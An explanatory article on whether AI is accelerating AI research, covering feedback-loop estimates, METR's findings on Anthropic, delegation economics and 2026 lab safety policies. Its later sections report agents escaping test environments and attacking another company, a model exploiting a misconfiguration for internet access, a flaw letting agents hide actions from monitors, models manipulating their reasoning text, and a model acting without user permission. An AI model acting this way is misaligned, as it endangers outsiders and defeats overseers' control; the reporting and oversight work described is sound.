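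In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ from how companies respond to prices. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers, and companies respond by using twice as much compute per researcher, σ is 1. A weaker response means a lower σ. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as the main training runs do. If they do, companies bought some of their extra compute because they needed bigger experiments, and the calculation wrongly includes it as a response to lower prices.

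A company could settle much of this question by giving randomly chosen teams more labour or more compute, but that is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using extra agents in place of extra people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Better algorithms may themselves need more compute. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with

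capabilities = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If A is 10 and T is 5, capabilities are 25. Doubling A changes nothing, while doubling T raises capabilities to 100. In such a world, agents that found brilliant algorithms would still have to wait for GPUs. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected larger runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size.

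METR researcher Kwa (2026) applied similar formulas to Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. If coding took no time, the researcher could do twice as much of everything else, so useful code could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore means either that code can partly replace other work or that much of the new code adds little. If σ is 1 and coding counts for half of the output, eight times as much code produces √8 (about 2.8) times as much research.

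Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates productivity. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. One reader replied to Kwa that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa's estimate is of researchers' output, so it doesn't show how much sooner a model is finished.

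### How strong the feedback loop is

If agents do speed up research, the next model arrives sooner and can speed up research further. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this loop has to be before progress keeps accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%, and multiply three of them:

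k = return to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of algorithms on capabilities

Above 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration. Below 1, each round adds less than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues use these inputs:

- **Return to research:** about 1. Algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a model needs to reach a given level, has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort.
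- **Effect of algorithms on capabilities:** about 6.5. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points.
- **Effect of capabilities on research effort:** almost no direct evidence. For k to reach 1, it would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means roughly 15% more research effort for each point on the index.

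To estimate the missing number, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers no speed-up at the start of this period and 4× at the end, the median answer in Anthropic's staff poll. A factor of 4 over 16 points is about 9% per point, and it gives

k = 1 × (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

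Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but is probably getting stronger. They also think the 4× figure is very likely too high. A rise in people's productivity increases total research effort by a smaller factor, because that effort also depends on compute. If the true factor were 2×, k would be 0.28.

A higher estimate of algorithmic progress would reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate, covering every stage of training, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. That would raise the return to research to ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and k to about 1.2. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, because companies run far more agents. OpenAI says the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If progress stayed the same,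 faster growth in effort would lower k.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper is mainly useful for showing which measurement matters most. A randomised comparison of successive models, like METR's pilot, could estimate the missing number much better than a staff poll.

Even a k above 1 might not last. Suppose training costs consist of two equal parts and agents can improve only one. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total from 1 to 0.55, and further work on it can never cut the total below 0.5. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes the low-hanging ones first. In METR's speedrun experiment, the agents' gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending,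 which fits this picture.

### The pace of Anthropic's models

Measuring whether new models are improving faster than before gives more direct evidence than staff estimates or formulas. It also includes the benefit when a team uses the days it saves to improve a model instead of releasing it sooner.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, includes a threshold for AI speeding up AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains its two conditions. First, capabilities must improve, or be about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and a brief jump doesn't count. Second, the increase must plausibly come from AI's automation of research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

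In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the 2× threshold and was not close to replacing its research staff. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5×, according to thezvi, and in a later card for a Haiku model it estimated about 1.7×. In early November it still didn't consider the threshold met. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reports.

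METR's November investigation gives a newer, higher estimate. According to The Indian Express, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If a 10-point improvement used to take eight months, it would now take a little over four.

METR's estimate includes unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training in July, August–September and September–October. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. The three finishing dates are close together, but the projects may have overlapped, so the dates don't show that each project was short.

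METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. Applying that share to the 1.9× estimate would attribute 0.72 of the extra 0.9 to AI, leaving a pace of about 1.2× without it.

It is a close call whether this crosses the threshold, because the interval includes 2× and the policy requires only a plausible link to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold as early as 15 July, but agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

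METR's finding is the best available evidence that AI makes models of a given capability arrive sooner, but it covers only one company and one index. KSL describes it as a finding about "well specified tasks", which are also the easiest for agents to practise and optimise. Progress on less well specified tasks could be slower. METR saw no significant bottlenecks ahead, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis, so outsiders can't judge how well METR tested for limits such as GPU supply.

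### What a steady line can hide

The public evidence looks less dramatic. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, notes that the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024 and has risen at a roughly steady rate since. Coding agents such as Claude Code arrived only in 2025, so they can't have caused that change. If they had greatly accelerated progress across the industry, one might expect the index to have sped up again.

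AI could have had an effect even if the line shows no clear bend, because nobody can see how the line would have continued without AI. Suppose the index rises by 15 points a year, 8 from extra compute and 7 from better algorithms. If growth in compute then slows and contributes only 5 points, while agents help add three points to the contribution from algorithms, bringing it to 10, the index still rises by 15 points a year and the slope doesn't change.

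Something like this is plausible, because research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, research effort has to keep growing for progress to stay steady. Agents may now supply some of that growth in place of additional staff.

A trend fitted to two years of data is also slow to show a change from the last few months, and the index can include a model only once outsiders can test it.

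A steeper line would be just as hard to interpret. In May 2026, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 had followed Opus 4.5 by less than three months, and that Mythos had come two months later. He warned that the jump to Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. Release dates are even weaker evidence, because a company can hold back a finished model or release an intermediate version.

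### Amodei and Naam

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that AI is already speeding up its own development. In an essay of 12 September he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". KSL reports that he therefore wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. He had access to internal results that outsiders couldn't see, and METR's later estimate supports his view of Anthropic's pace.

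In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, published the same month, the futurist and novelist Naam accepts that AI helps to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion summarises his reasons: in OpenAI's data, agents automate only short pieces of research; each increase in capability brings a smaller speed-up; further progress needs exponentially more compute and money; and overall progress shows no sign of accelerating.

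METR's findings have made the last of these reasons out of date, at least for Anthropic, but the argument about diminishing returns still stands. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where persistent models have recently gone from poor to excellent, and that AI research could see similar progress.

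Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the claim that AI speeds up progress is separated from the claim that the loop can run by itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, an improvement of 1 from any other source leads to a further k, which leads to k², and so on. If k stays constant and below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

With k at 0.56, progress would eventually become about 2.3 times as fast as without the loop and then stop accelerating. Amodei's claim that AI has made progress much faster is therefore compatible with Naam's claim that no runaway has begun. They still disagree about the size of the effect. If Naam's measure corresponds to k, a loop that needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger to run away has a k of 0.1 to 0.2 and would raise the pace by at most 25%, which is well below METR's estimate of AI's contribution.

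Running more agents may strengthen the loop only up to a point. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that parallel agents help solve many problems quickly but add much less on the hardest ones, where the gains from adding agents shrink fast and may stop. If so, a company with 30,000 agents could finish its routine work sooner and still have to wait for a better idea. Naam acknowledges that the experimental data are thin.

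The strongest reason to expect k to rise is that Anthropic's staff reported being twice as productive with the newest internal model as with Mythos 5. With Cunningham and colleagues' other inputs, a doubling would put k above 1 between the two models if the newer one scored less than about 4.5 points higher on the Epoch index (ln 2 × 6.5). That score isn't public, and informal estimates of personal productivity are a poor measure of total research effort. Anthropic could quickly address both problems by publishing the score and a controlled comparison of the two models.

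## Decisions that still need people

For now, people still direct the feedback loop. According to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), OpenAI says people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

A decision may need a person because models lack the judgement to make it, nobody can reliably check the answer, a mistake would cause irreversible harm, or the law holds a person or company responsible. More capable models might have the judgement, but their mistakes could still cause irreversible harm, and they wouldn't take over a company's legal duties.

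### From the model's purpose to its release

Suppose a company can afford one new model, either a cheap one that answers customer support questions or a slower one for chemists. Agents can estimate what each would cost and how well it might score. But the choice also depends on what the company wants to sell and which risks it will accept, such as helping someone make a poison. No program can check the answer, and the company never finds out how the model it didn't build would have done. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with Claude, now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, so choosing among them matters more than it used to.

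If the company picks the support model, it needs a measure of success, such as the share of conversations that end without an employee stepping in. A model could raise that share by solving customers' problems or by making it hard to reach an employee, and the score would be the same either way. Agents can propose measures and search them for loopholes, but someone who knows what the model is for has to make the final choice of measure, because a score can't show whether it measures the right thing.

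The company's old support chats would make useful training data, but customers may have mentioned illnesses or debts in them and never agreed to this use. A program can find phone numbers and read licence labels, but it can't tell whether the person who attached a licence had the right to do so. Deleting a chat from the dataset doesn't remove what a trained model has learned from it, so removing it after training may mean training the model again. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company policies, notes that the EU AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and somebody at the company has to vouch for that summary.

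A person should set the limits on an agent's access, and software should enforce them. An agent that prepares the data might ask for internet access, a database password or permission to start jobs on the cluster. Its own view of what it needs is weak evidence that it needs it, and nobody can get back data that has left the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi recounts that OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

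A team has to decide whether to start a long training run based on small trials that may not predict the result. The run uses GPUs that other projects need, and if it fails, that GPU time is lost. Stopping a run is much easier to reverse, because the team can resume from a checkpoint.

A release may be impossible to reverse, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but not copies that other people have downloaded. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, divides the release decision among several groups of people. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. Some of these duties are now legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's procedures to its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier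 AI Act and the EU AI Act. It covers released models and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around human oversight.

According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Agents can assemble the evidence for a release, but a court can't hold an agent liable if the release goes wrong.

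### A rule for delegating

Whether to delegate a decision depends on three questions. Can someone check the result cheaply? Can someone undo the action? What does an error cost? A rough formula combines them:

expected cost of delegating = c + p × m × L

Here c is the cost of checking the agent's work, p is the chance that the work contains a serious error, m is the share of such errors that the check misses, and L is the cost of a missed error, including undoing it. A team should delegate if the total is lower than the cost of having a person do the work, including the cost of that person's mistakes. The formula leaves out the agent's fees and the cost of repairing the errors the check finds.

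The table applies it to a data-loading script and a new RL reward. The error rates are invented, and the costs are $200 an hour for an engineer's time and $2.50 an hour for a GPU.

| Task for the agent | c | p | m | L | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading script for small experiments | $100 | 20% | 5% | $10,000 | $200 |
| The same script for a large run | $100 | 20% | 5% | $2.4 million | $24,100 |
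| RL reward, automatic tests only | $0 | 30% | 50% | $18,000 | $2,700 |
| RL reward, after a person reads answers | $800 | 30% | 10% | $18,000 | $1,340 |

An engineer might need three hours to write the loading script, at a cost of $600. The team can confirm in half an hour that the agent's version produces the same tokens as the old loader and completes a short run, so it should delegate the script to the agent. If a bug gets through, the team can restore the old script in a minute but has to repeat the experiments that used the faulty one.

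The same script is far riskier when it feeds a large run. A person could write the same bug, so the team mainly needs a better check. If a full day of tests ($1,600) cut the share of missed errors to 0.5%, the expected cost would fall from $24,100 to $4,000.

An agent can write a reward program for the support model that gives a point for each conversation that ends without an employee. Automatic tests can confirm that the program counts correctly, but not that the customers got help. A flawed reward could waste three days on 100 GPUs, or $18,000. It's worth having a person spend four hours reading the highest-scoring conversations from a short trial, because a model that has found a loophole will probably score well by using it. The agent can run the trial. If the team finds the flaw later, it can return to an earlier checkpoint, unless it has already used the faulty model to write data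 for other models.

A person should still approve the launch of a large run. Olmo 3's pretraining took about 977,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $2.4 million at $2.50 an hour. A day of an engineer's time pays for itself if it lowers the chance of wasting the run by 0.07 percentage points. Agents can run the small trials and collect the results, but letting them give the final approval would gain little, because the decision takes so little human time compared with the run.

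Pausing a run on 1,024 GPUs for half an hour wastes about $1,280, a small cost if the alarm might be real. Software can therefore have permission to pause a run but not to resume it. IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI has proposed a similar rule, under which a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

The formula helps little when a missed error harms outsiders. Nobody can put a sensible price on an attack on another company's systems, and a team doesn't know the error rates of a model it has just trained. Both problems arose in 2026.

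### What developers changed after the incidents of 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies in which three companies had set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked another company.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case which work could resume. It paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which alert staff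 to likely violations of critical security boundaries. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

In September, an OpenAI model in a training run exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, and resumed on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet.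 The pause was useful because those flaws had been there during training.

OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before it resumed. The only outside evidence concerns a separate review earlier in the year, in which METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

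People don't always make these decisions carefully. Months before the July attack, two employees told OpenAI executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times investigation republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously. David Robinson, a former employee who helped write OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, wants AI companies to use several layers of safeguards, as nuclear plants and airports do, so that one person's error doesn't cause a disaster (People Matters, *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*).

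### Safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes a more formal way to decide, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI admits it can't yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

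The guidelines would require several kinds of human work:

- People as well as programs review the training data, and the team adjusts its graders and studies earlier runs.
- Before the run, staff set out how it might go wrong and record any dissent.
- The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run.
- The managers in charge answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.
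- The team keeps track of every later use of a model's output, such as training data or grades, so that it can undo the effects if the model turns out to be misaligned.

The last item is important because subliminal learning can pass on a misaligned model's traits through data that looks harmless.

Three vetoes are safer than one only if the people who hold them judge independently. If each person would stop half of the dangerous runs, and their errors were unrelated, an eighth of those runs would go ahead. If pressure to meet the same release date made all three miss the same runs, half would go ahead. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management. He wants OpenAI to treat any attempt by a model to break the rules as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it.

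### Later changes, and who can verify them

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) makes some of these practices standard. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that the company can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction.

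Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

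On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve security. It also introduced a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

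The 14-day wait should delay progress by much less than 14 days, because Anthropic can keep using its older models. If a new model makes research 10% faster than the previous one, the older model does in 14 days what the new one would do in 12.7, a loss of 1.3 days. A 90-day wait would lose about eight days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day wait would lose seven days and the 90-day wait 45. The wait may be more valuable as time for people to test a model before it helps build its successor.

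Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic keeps to the rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it starts. The wait also doesn't apply to work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. The boundary can be unclear; for example, an agent that speeds up the code for safety experiments may also have sped up the training of the next model.

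### Whether direction and review will be enough

Anthropic expects the human role to keep narrowing. Many of its staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code at the company. Once Claude's code reaches that level, Anthropic expects people to stop writing code and only review it. In research, people would decide which experiments are worth running and which results to trust. Each person would direct much more work than before.

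People might lose even this role if models learn good judgement. Anthropic thinks models may learn research taste as they learned to explain jokes, after a period of doing it badly. In its next-step test, newer models made better suggestions than older ones. But Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce the judgement needed to choose the right problems. More data and computing might not close the gap between a competent researcher and a great one, and developers would then need a new idea.

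In *TasteVal*, at least one model matched or beat specialists at designing experiments with a clear score, which supports the optimists. The agents that worked without a score wrote papers that the original researchers rejected. This difference makes sense because RL needs a score too, so decisions that can't be reliably checked are hard to train for as well as hard to delegate. Developers could use experts' opinions as the score, but a model might then learn to sound convincing instead of choosing well. Anthropic argues that progress doesn't depend much on such choices, because most of it comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, models could speed up research a great deal even if they never develop good taste.

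Another objection is that people who only review will gradually get worse at reviewing. A reviewer who has spent years debugging data loaders knows where the mistakes tend to be. Anthropic describes a career in which new employees carry out tasks that others specify, later design their own approach to a goal, and finally choose which problems to work on. If Claude does the early tasks, newcomers need another way to develop the judgement that senior work requires.

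The evidence for lost understanding in Anthropic's article is a set of remarks by staff. One employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore." Another regretted that asking Claude for help replaces small favours between colleagues, which also kept them aware of each other's work. These remarks show that some people feel less in touch with their work, but not that they miss more bugs. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers approved changes without comment more often, but they also had twice as many to read, so the cause could be lack of time as easily as lost skill.

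Programmers rely on compilers even though few of them could write the machine code a compiler produces. They seldom need to check that code, because a compiler follows fixed rules and rarely makes mistakes. An agent, however, can misunderstand the task, so a reviewer has to understand the task well enough to notice.

A company could measure the loss of skill with an experiment. It could pick half its engineers at random to write some code by hand every week for six months, while the others only direct agents and review code. Both groups would then review the same changes, some with planted bugs. If the engineers who still wrote code found clearly more bugs, the company would have a good reason to set aside time for writing code by hand, even if that slowed the team in the short term.

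Practice won't help reviewers who lack the information they need. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns that developers can rely less and less on a model's written reasoning to learn what it intends. Kahn reports that advanced models can manipulate this text and sometimes finish complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki expects that a lack of confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit AI progress. He still wants to automate research, but in a way that keeps people involved in improving the models.

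On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, went further and argued that even a system designed to follow instructions could become hard to control if people no longer understood its decisions. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that they proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and requiring new safeguards before systems cross each threshold. To apply such a limit, developers would have to measure both how capable the systems are and how well people still understand the systems they approve.
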